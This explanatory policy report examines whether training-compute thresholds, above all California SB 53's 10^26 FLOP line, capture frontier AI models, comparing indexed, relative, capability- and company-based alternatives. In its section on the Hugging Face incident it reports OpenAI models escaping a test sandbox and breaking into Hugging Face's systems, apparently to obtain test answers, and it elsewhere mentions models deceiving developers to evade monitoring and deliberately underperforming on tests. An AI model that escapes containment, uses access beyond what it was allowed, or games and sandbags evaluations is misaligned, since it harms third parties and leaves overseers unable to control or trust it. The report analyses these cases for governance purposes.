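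| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | From January 2027 | For companies with revenue above $500 million, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | October 2023 to January 2025 | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and test results |

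A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its provider can argue that it does not. California defines any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, with no provision for rebuttal. The New York and Illinois details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

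President Trump rescinded the executive order on taking office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the administration has since worked to remove AI rules it considers burdensome. States have continued to pass their own AI laws.

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, according to the California Department of Technology, which has to review the law's definitions every year. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework.

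### Estimating a model's training compute

The rule of thumb for pretraining compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, follows from the steps of training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

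6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than three times the European threshold and just over a third of the American one. The provider would have to notify the European Commission, but in California the model would not count as a frontier model. Later training could still take the model over the American threshold, but that would require another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the pretraining compute.

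For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Using the larger number would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23.

### Better algorithms and reinforcement learning

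Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, for instance by choosing better data or changing the network's design. Suppose such improvements cut the compute needed by two-thirds every year. In two years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the new model.

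In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, the research group Epoch AI argues that adjusting the compute threshold from time to time will probably not be enough, because developers now gain much of a model's ability in ways other than pretraining. Such adjustments would be enough, it argues, if better pretraining were the only change. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a better model.

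Reinforcement learning has made training compute a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. Epoch's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

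DeepSeek's R1-Zero also improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model.

Adding a tenth to the 400-billion-parameter model's total would bring it to just under 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still far below the American threshold. California's definition counts those extra operations but gives them the same weight as any others. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on certain tests, a reasoning model does as well as an ordinary model trained with ten times the compute. By that estimate, the model in the example would perform on those tests like an ordinary one trained with nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

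Reinforcement learning may not stay such a small part of total training compute. In 2025 Epoch estimated that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If that growth continued, more models would cross the 10²⁶ threshold, including some that the threshold now misses. But some compute would still go uncounted. Developers often train a separate reward model to score the main model's attempts, and Epoch points out that the rules exclude the compute used to build it.

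### Longer reasoning at use

A training-compute threshold does not measure how long a model reasons when someone uses it. The philosopher Toby Ord warned that developers might therefore use their chips to run models rather than train them, and get dangerous abilities from a model well below the threshold.

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested whether training compute still identifies these models during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The answer matters to MIRI's governance team, which has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

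Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by their training compute and by the number of tokens they used on a test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, the comparison was how many tokens each training group needed to reach 70%. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million:

1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4

The study gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but its own token counts give about 14 times, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The mistake does not affect the conclusion much, because both figures fall within the one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated earlier for the same tradeoff.

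The trade may take less computation than the token counts suggest, since a smaller model does less work for each token. If the model with less training had a third as many parameters, using 14 times as many tokens would take less than five times the computation.

The results partly support keeping compute thresholds. Scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. A developer therefore cannot keep making up for a small training run by letting the model think for longer.

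Each group in the comparison contains different models. A recent model with little training compute may do well because of better algorithms or distillation, and the averages cannot separate these from the effect of longer reasoning. Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, avoids much of this problem. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher on every test at every level of reasoning. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks.

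The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder tests. This supports using compute thresholds, because designing a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network is probably closer to a hard test than an easy one. But a threshold also has to distinguish between models close to it on either side. If the same trade-off between training compute and tokens holds at larger scales, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too little to count as a frontier model in California, could match some results of one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would count, provided that the first model's user paid for about 14 times as many tokens.

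This gain cannot simply be added to the tenfold gain from training in reasoning. That training works in large part by teaching a model to make good use of a long answer, so the two estimates partly measure the same thing.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Longer reasoning can also produce training data. A developer lets a model reason at length about a set of problems, keeps the best solutions, and trains a second model of the same size to reach them more quickly. The second model can then work on harder problems, and the developer repeats the process. Ord also worried that this loop could produce steadily better models without a large training run. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether any company was running such a loop, but found that it was becoming much more affordable. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests was falling by a median factor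 of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging gave very different rates.

The total compute behind a distilled model includes its own training, the training of the larger model it learned from, and generating that larger model's outputs. Epoch AI found that current policies typically count only the distilled model's own training. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the same ratio may not apply now. If it did, a company that had used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model could make one nearly as capable with 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

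California would still have some authority over that company, because training the large model makes it a frontier developer. A different company that trained its model on the large model's outputs might never come near the compute threshold. Its model could be just as capable, but the company would have no duties under SB 53.

The laws also differ on synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Epoch reports that the EU counts the compute used to generate it, while the 2023 executive order did not. California's definition does not mention synthetic data. Microsoft's phi-4 relied unusually heavily on such data, and generating it took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Two regulators could therefore correctly calculate different compute totals for the same model.

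### Many data centres and many agents

Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over several data centres, weakens enforcement of the definition more than the definition itself. The export limit on computers applied to each machine, so buyers could get round it by linking small ones. SB 53 counts all the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting the run does not lower the total. But an inspector who visits one site would see only part of the work. If four companies each contributed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would exceed the American threshold even though no company had done so alone, and it might be hard to say which one was the developer.

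Teams of agents are a bigger problem. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, that carries out a task over many steps. Epoch shows that OpenAI's o3 model did much better with tools than without them, with no additional training compute. A company can also run many agents together and have them divide up the work or check each other's results. If it runs a thousand copies of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the training compute is still 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the team combines several different models, the law applies the compute threshold to each one separately, although their combined abilities may be what matters.

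### Claude models below the line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons of test scores, because Claude models are among the most capable in the world and 10²⁶ FLOP is the threshold that American laws use.

SB 53 provides a standard for judging that number by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Assuming McCandlish counted reinforcement learning, as the legal definition requires, the compute threshold now excludes several models that are at the frontier by any ordinary meaning of the term.

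If even one of Anthropic's models has crossed SB 53's training-compute threshold, the company is a frontier developer. Because its revenue is also far above $500 million, it must still publish a safety framework and follow it. But it would not have to publish the required report when it released a model below the threshold, and SB 53 only encourages it to report critical safety incidents involving such a model. Anthropic may well do both anyway, but the public would be relying on its goodwill.

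The gap is a problem for a law whose main purpose is to gather information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators can make better policy later. If many of the most capable models are outside the reporting duties, the state will collect less of that evidence, and what it does collect may make the risks look smaller than they are.

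The California Legislature expected SB 53's compute threshold to miss some dangerous models eventually. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. McCandlish's comments, made only about a year later, were about new models from one of the largest companies.

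McCandlish's statement does less to undermine the EU's compute threshold, which is a tenth of SB 53's. A Claude model that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall outside SB 53 but would still be well above the threshold for the EU's presumption.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, during an internal test of their hacking skills. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the incident did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the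 incidents triggered the state's AI safety law.

Reporting the Hugging Face incident was not mandatory mainly because of how state laws define a reportable incident, rather than because of the compute threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines that definition in detail. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial loss was limited.

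The fourth category, which does not require harm, applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met. The models had bypassed their restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The third condition was the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in that injures nobody falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

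KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains this more simply, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability on set tasks. Under either reading, the state had no clear right to a report.

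SB 53's definition of an incident was enough to exclude the break-in, whatever the models' training compute, and there is no good evidence that the compute threshold also excluded it. The reporting duty covers only incidents that involve a frontier model, so the compute threshold would have mattered if both OpenAI models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither KQED nor Arnold and Llerena give a figure for either model, and the officials' reported explanation concerned the threshold for incidents.

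Lowering California's line to 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore not have made the incident reportable. A wider definition of an incident would have helped, but only for models above the line. That is a serious limitation given McCandlish's statement, because the same break-in by a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could still go unreported. Late amendments to the bill introduced both limits, excluding models below the compute line and restricting some categories of incident to actual harm (California Assembly, 2025).

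Training compute may also fail to identify a model that causes an incident before its training is finished. SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by how much compute it intends to use, but defines a frontier model by how much went into training it. A model that escapes containment halfway through a planned run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP has used only 8 × 10²⁵, so it is arguably not a frontier model yet. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one technology executive warned that the new duties could also protect it from smaller competitors. If legislators adopt the idea, they will have to say whether the duty begins when a company plans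 a large run or only when the compute used passes the threshold.

European law gave a different result. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says OpenAI notified EU authorities, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable there, though future ones may not be. The EU's lower compute threshold may not explain the difference, because its incident rules also differ.

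California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But a lawsuit comes after the event, and this one followed public disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI. A reporting duty is most useful for incidents that nobody chooses to disclose.

### Compute as a first screen

People who defend compute thresholds want a quick way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and do not usually claim that compute measures danger. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, accepts that developers know the figure roughly in advance, that auditors can check it later, and that it is comparable across companies. Epoch also expected new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute.

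The size of a large training run supports this argument. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days and cost roughly $140 million. A company would not do this by accident, and it would struggle to hide the run from an auditor who can see its contracts and electricity bills.

Some of these advantages have weakened. A developer can plan pretraining quite precisely but may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the results improve, so it may not know the total compute in advance. Comparisons between companies are less reliable when one distils its models and another does not, or when two laws treat synthetic data differently. Compute is still much easier to check than a model's ability to design a pathogen. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to favour definitions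 that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training, and compute still meets all of these criteria fairly well.

Compute is harder to defend as a useful first screen at 10²⁶. In medical screening, false alarms are acceptable because a better test follows, but missing many patients is not, because they get no second test. The EU's presumption allows for false alarms in the same way, since a provider can show that a particular model above the threshold is harmless. Under SB 53, however, a model below California's threshold gets no second check. McCandlish's statement suggests that this threshold misses a large share of the models it was meant to find, at least at one leading company.

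Ruiloba Portilla's results do not contradict this. Compute can be a good guide to ability across models whose training compute differs by a factor of a thousand and still be a poor one among the leading models, whose totals are much closer together. An error of one order of magnitude hardly matters when separating a $10,000 training run from a $100 million one, but it matters a great deal for a model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

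A lower threshold would therefore be a better screen. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the 400-billion-parameter model and any Claude model between the two current thresholds. At the chip prices assumed above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, so the threshold would cover more small companies, although California already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Cheaper computing would also eventually make the threshold cover too many models, but that is easier to notice and correct than a missed model.

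A lower threshold would still miss the distilled model at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it could not account for how much reasoning time or how many agents a user adds later. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models might create "a false sense of security", according to KQED. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. By November 2026 his administration was recommending baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

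Training compute is a better test of which companies a law should cover than of which models. A company that has spent $140 million on one training run has the staff to write a safety framework, and probably has other models worth asking about, including distilled ones. SB 53 uses a compute threshold to define a frontier developer. It then uses the same threshold to decide which of that developer's models need a published report and which models' incidents the developer must report to the state, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside those duties.

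## What could define the scope of AI oversight better than one number?

By 1 January 2027 the California Department of Technology must advise the state legislature on whether to change SB 53's definitions, including its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The law tells the department to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to follow a federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow;
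- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a company can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that the law will apply;
- how complicated it is to work out whom and what the law covers;
- whether people outside the company can check the answer.

These considerations favour things that are easy to count, and none of them is about whether the definition covers the dangerous models. Only the general instruction that a "frontier model" should be at the frontier addresses that. If the department gave the list too much weight, it would probably recommend keeping only a compute threshold.

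### Five invented models

Suppose that five models exist, and that a higher score on a general test means a more capable model, with no maximum score.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | 92 | Large |
| B | 6 × 10²⁵ | 100 | Large |
| C | 8 × 10²⁴ | 91 | Small |
| D | 2 × 10²⁵ | 60, but strong in biology | Small |
| E | 2 × 10²⁶ | 75 | Large |

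Regulators would want to examine A, B and C because of their general ability, and D because it might help someone make a biological weapon. E took a lot of computing to train, but it is unremarkable and raises no concerns.

| Rule | Covers | Misses | Covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | A, E | B, C, D | E |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A, B, D, E | C | E |
| Score of at least 90 | A, B, C | D | None |
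| Large developer | A, B, E | C, D | E |

The threshold in the American state laws does worst, since it misses the best of the five models and covers the one that needs no attention. The lower threshold misses only C, which could be a distilled model. The test score flags no model unnecessarily, but it misses D because a general score is a poor measure of one dangerous skill. The rule about developers misses both models from small companies. These results depend on the invented numbers, and a different set of models could make the test score look worse and the compute threshold look better.

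### A lower or indexed compute threshold

Lowering the compute threshold would be the easiest change, and whether a model is covered could still be determined early and verified by outsiders. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would also match the European one.

The number of models above a fixed threshold could grow quickly, though. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the think tank Center for Data Innovation. That is growth of about 88% a year. No model on the market had crossed this threshold when the Biden administration first used it in 2023, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025.

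The article doesn't give Epoch's method. The projection depends on which models count as notable and on developers continuing to make their training runs bigger. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and if other companies do the same, the count will be lower than projected. A lower count would not mean there were fewer capable models to watch.

A legislature could instead index the threshold, so that it changes every year by a formula. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. Each doubling means that developers need half as much compute for the same result. If 10²⁶ was the right threshold in October 2023, the equivalent 38 months later, in December 2026, would be:

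10²⁶ ÷ 2^(38 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This threshold would cover A, B, D and E, though D only just. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds every year, the threshold would now be about 3 × 10²⁴, which would cover C as well. Nobody can measure the rate precisely, so companies and officials would argue about the formula instead of the threshold.

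Legislators can also choose the wrong index. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a $10 million cost limit for fine-tuning and would have adjusted it each year for consumer prices. Consumer prices usually rise, while the price of computing falls. If consumer prices rose 3% and computing prices fell 30% each year, the amount of computing a company could do without reaching the limit would grow by about 47% a year.

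### A threshold that follows the leaders

A relative threshold depends on the best or largest current models. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Model A had the largest run, so the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the law would cover models A, B and E.

A relative threshold like this one is a good way to keep a law narrow. If every developer doubled its training compute, the threshold would double too, and the law would cover the same companies. The number of covered models should therefore grow much more slowly than Epoch projects for a fixed threshold, unless more companies catch up with the leader.

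Under another version, from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model or system is "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A regulator would compare a new model with the best model of a year earlier. If the earlier model scored 88, A, B and C would qualify. A year from now, the regulator would compare new models with B, and they would have to score at least 100.

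A company could therefore release a copy of C next year without being covered, although the copy would be just as dangerous as the original. Exempting the copy may be acceptable if the law is mainly meant to give the government early warning of new abilities, because the government would have had a year to study models like C. It is a bad idea if the law is meant to keep certain abilities away from criminals, because a model that can help design a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one.

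The choice between an index and a relative threshold depends on what oversight is meant to keep covering. An index based on efficiency lowers the threshold over time to cover the same level of ability, while a threshold based on the largest training run usually rises to cover the same few leaders.

Relative definitions make it hard to determine early whether a model will be covered, because a company that starts training in January cannot know what its rivals will have released by June. They are also difficult to verify from outside, since a leading company may have a stronger model it has not announced. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing a fixed figure each year and applying it to every training run that starts in that year. The figure would sometimes be wrong, but developers would know which threshold applied when they started training.

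The EU combines a fixed threshold with a relative definition. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but as the Center for Data Innovation points out, it defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

### Testing what a model can do

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to define the scope of oversight by capabilities instead of compute. Under its proposal, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would work with companies to write a definition based on abilities relevant to the risks in question, and would update it regularly.

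Experts already tend to identify leading models this way. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues gave eight examples of frontier models, including Grok 3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. Pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of even the European threshold.

Governments also respond to what models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release, although the White House's June order set up only a voluntary scheme. CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, so the federal government already has some of the staff and access needed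 to apply a definition based on capability.

A definition based on capability would need several tests. The American state bills that CSIS compared all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Each of these would need at least one test. In the example, a biology test would catch model D, and together with the general score it would cover all four models of concern without including E. No other pair of rules in the example does as well, but this result holds only if the tests work perfectly.

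Real tests are less reliable. If the general test had a three-point margin of error, A and C might both fall on the wrong side of 90. The score also depends on how long the model may reason and which tools it can use. Suppose C scores 84 when it writes 10,000 tokens for each problem and 91 when it writes 100,000. The law would have to specify which score counts, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would argue for the 10,000-token limit. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a known test, which is one reason to keep some questions secret.

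Capability tests also do poorly on most of California's practical considerations. Nobody can run them before training, and they are much more complicated than multiplying parameters by tokens. To repeat a test, an outside laboratory needs access to the model and has to know how to get the best performance out of it. If every developer had to run a full set of tests to find out whether the law applied, thousands of harmless models would go through them. A low compute threshold could exempt most of these models. A threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would still require testing for C.

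### Regulating the company

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale University have proposed an entity-based approach, in which coverage depends on characteristics of the developer, such as its size or research spending. A company above the limit could then have duties for everything it builds, including small distilled models and models that only its own staff use.

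Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, make a similar argument about auditing. They want auditors to examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, because risk also depends on the company's hardware and how its managers make decisions. They point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never deploys it externally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

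An entity-based rule is very practical. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts this year's training run, and accountants already check the figure. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. Research spending is harder to verify, because a company that makes cars or runs a search engine has some freedom to decide which of its engineers count as working on AI.

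A revenue threshold can miss developers that spend heavily before they sell anything. A start-up might raise $2 billion from investors and spend it on training while it still has no revenue. California would not treat it as a large developer, but a measure of spending would cover it.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not become law, defines its scope by spending instead of compute. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover any entity that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The bill would therefore cover a large company that released only distilled models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which fall below both the American and European compute thresholds.

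The effect of a dollar limit also changes without anyone amending it. At those chip prices, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. If the price of computing halved, the same money would buy twice as much, so small companies could train larger models and remain exempt. This would spare them duties meant for large companies, but it would also leave more powerful models outside the rules.

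C and D show the main weakness of an entity-based rule. A small company can distil a capable model or train a specialised one, and the rule will not cover that company however dangerous the model is. The limit legislators choose determines which companies are exempt. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised SB 53's revenue limit for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. As a result, a company with $300 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework.

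### Use and setting

Other laws apply to what people do with AI. The Center for Data Innovation cites as examples Colorado's law on automated decision-making, California's rules on the same subject, and amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act. Under such a rule, a bank that lets software reject loan applications has duties whether the software is a huge language model or a simple statistical formula, so the rule would still apply after almost any change in how developers build AI.

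The bank also knows how it uses the software, and a rejected customer or an inspector can often find out. But the Center for Data Innovation sees these laws as a separate layer for discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, and it wants frontier AI laws to focus on catastrophic risks. This makes sense, because terrorists will not tell a regulator how they intend to use a model.

Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as a possible alternative to compute. This measure would suit harms that grow with popularity, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice to millions of people. It would have been a poor guide to Mythos, which had a restricted release when the government was most worried about it.

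A law could also regulate a particular activity inside the laboratory. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, described there as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The cap would apply even to a model trained with little compute. It would be hard to decide how much human input is enough. If an employee glances at each of the model's proposals and clicks "approve", the process technically has human input, although the employee may not understand the proposals. Inspectors would have to rely on the company for detailed records of who decided what.

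### Several criteria, and a power to designate

A proposed Californian ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of a company:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI making up a substantial part of its value or operations;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
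- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services;
- training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, or an adjusted threshold set by a commission;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

It adds a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems. A list like this makes it hard for a company to avoid the law by changing one number. For example, the start-up with $2 billion from investors and no revenue would exceed the limit for capital raised.

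How a law combines its criteria matters as much as the numbers it sets. If a model must meet every criterion, the law will miss any dangerous model that fails even one. In the example, requiring both 10²⁶ FLOP and a score of 90 covers only A. If meeting either criterion is enough, the law covers A, B, C and E, which is more useful but includes the false alarm. Adding more alternative criteria would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and companies would have more figures to work out.

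The power to designate individual models lets officials cover some that general criteria miss. CSIS notes that the EU can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. In the example, the threshold of 10²⁵ would cover A, B, D and E, and officials could add C. E's provider could then try to show that its model is much less capable than the best ones and should not be covered.

D's provider might make the same argument. D scores only 60, so it is further behind the leaders in general ability than E is. Officials would have to reject the argument because of D's skill in biology, which they could do only if they had tested for it. A rebuttal procedure that considered only general ability would wrongly release D from oversight.

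Designation also depends on someone noticing the model. If C's developer publishes it, outside researchers can test it and alert the authorities. If the developer uses it only in-house and has no duty to report it, the government may hear about it from a whistleblower or after an accident. A company can estimate its compute more easily than it can predict designation, so the designation power does poorly on early determination. The law could reduce this uncertainty by listing the grounds for designation and letting the company respond before new duties begin.

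The United States has already restricted models by name. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government could act quickly without agreeing on what a frontier model is. But rules made one model at a time give other developers little idea of what to expect.

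The need to keep state laws consistent makes it harder for states to try better definitions. The Center for Data Innovation reports that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which the compute threshold in California's SB 53 can miss. In March 2026 New York removed this provision and adopted California's wording. Illinois uses the same threshold, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft federal bill. Companies benefit from following one definition, but a weakness in California's definition now affects three states' laws and might also affect federal law.

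### The dispute over a federal threshold

A federal bill drafted by Anthropic would use 10²⁵ FLOP instead. The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked that threshold in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" while the draft was circulating in Congress in October 2026. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

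Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, citing the dangers of biological attacks, widespread job losses and humans losing effective control of AI. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the objection that the threshold is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. Sacks argued that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb, which could help well-funded laboratories such as Anthropic.

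Sacks is right about fixed costs. If complying with the bill cost $2 million per model, it would add about 14% to the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at the chip prices assumed earlier, but only 1.4% to the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The word "eventually" is also fair, given Epoch's projection.

The comparison with 10²⁷ is less convincing. The largest training runs may well use that much, but most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of it. A threshold close to 10²⁷ would therefore exempt most of the models made by the company that Sacks thinks the bill would favour. The efficiency index, which gave 1.9 × 10²⁵ for December 2026, also suggests Anthropic's number is not far from a present-day equivalent of the 2023 threshold.

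*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates criticised the same draft from the other direction, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. A lower threshold would not resolve their complaint, because a bill can cover many models and still give officials too little power over them.

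A minimum developer size would address most of Sacks's worry about small firms. If the bill applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as SB 53's heaviest duties do, it could not cover most of Silicon Valley. In the example, adding this condition to the 10²⁵ threshold would leave A, B and E and remove only D, the one that is strong in biology. So the condition protects small companies by giving up oversight of their models, including some that the bill is meant to cover.

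A better rule would use a company's size to decide how much it has to do. Large developers could publish safety frameworks and pay for audits, while a small developer above 10²⁵ FLOP would only have to notify the government and let CAISI test its model at public expense. That would probably take D's developer a few weeks of staff time, and the government would learn about the biology risk. If the test found nothing worrying, the developer would have no further duties for that model.

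Sacks might reply that small duties tend to grow, and the Californian recommendations of November 2026 partly support this concern. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A two-person start-up could not afford much of that, so the state would have to keep the baseline very light or pay for the testing.

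## Who should be able to change the definition, and how fast?

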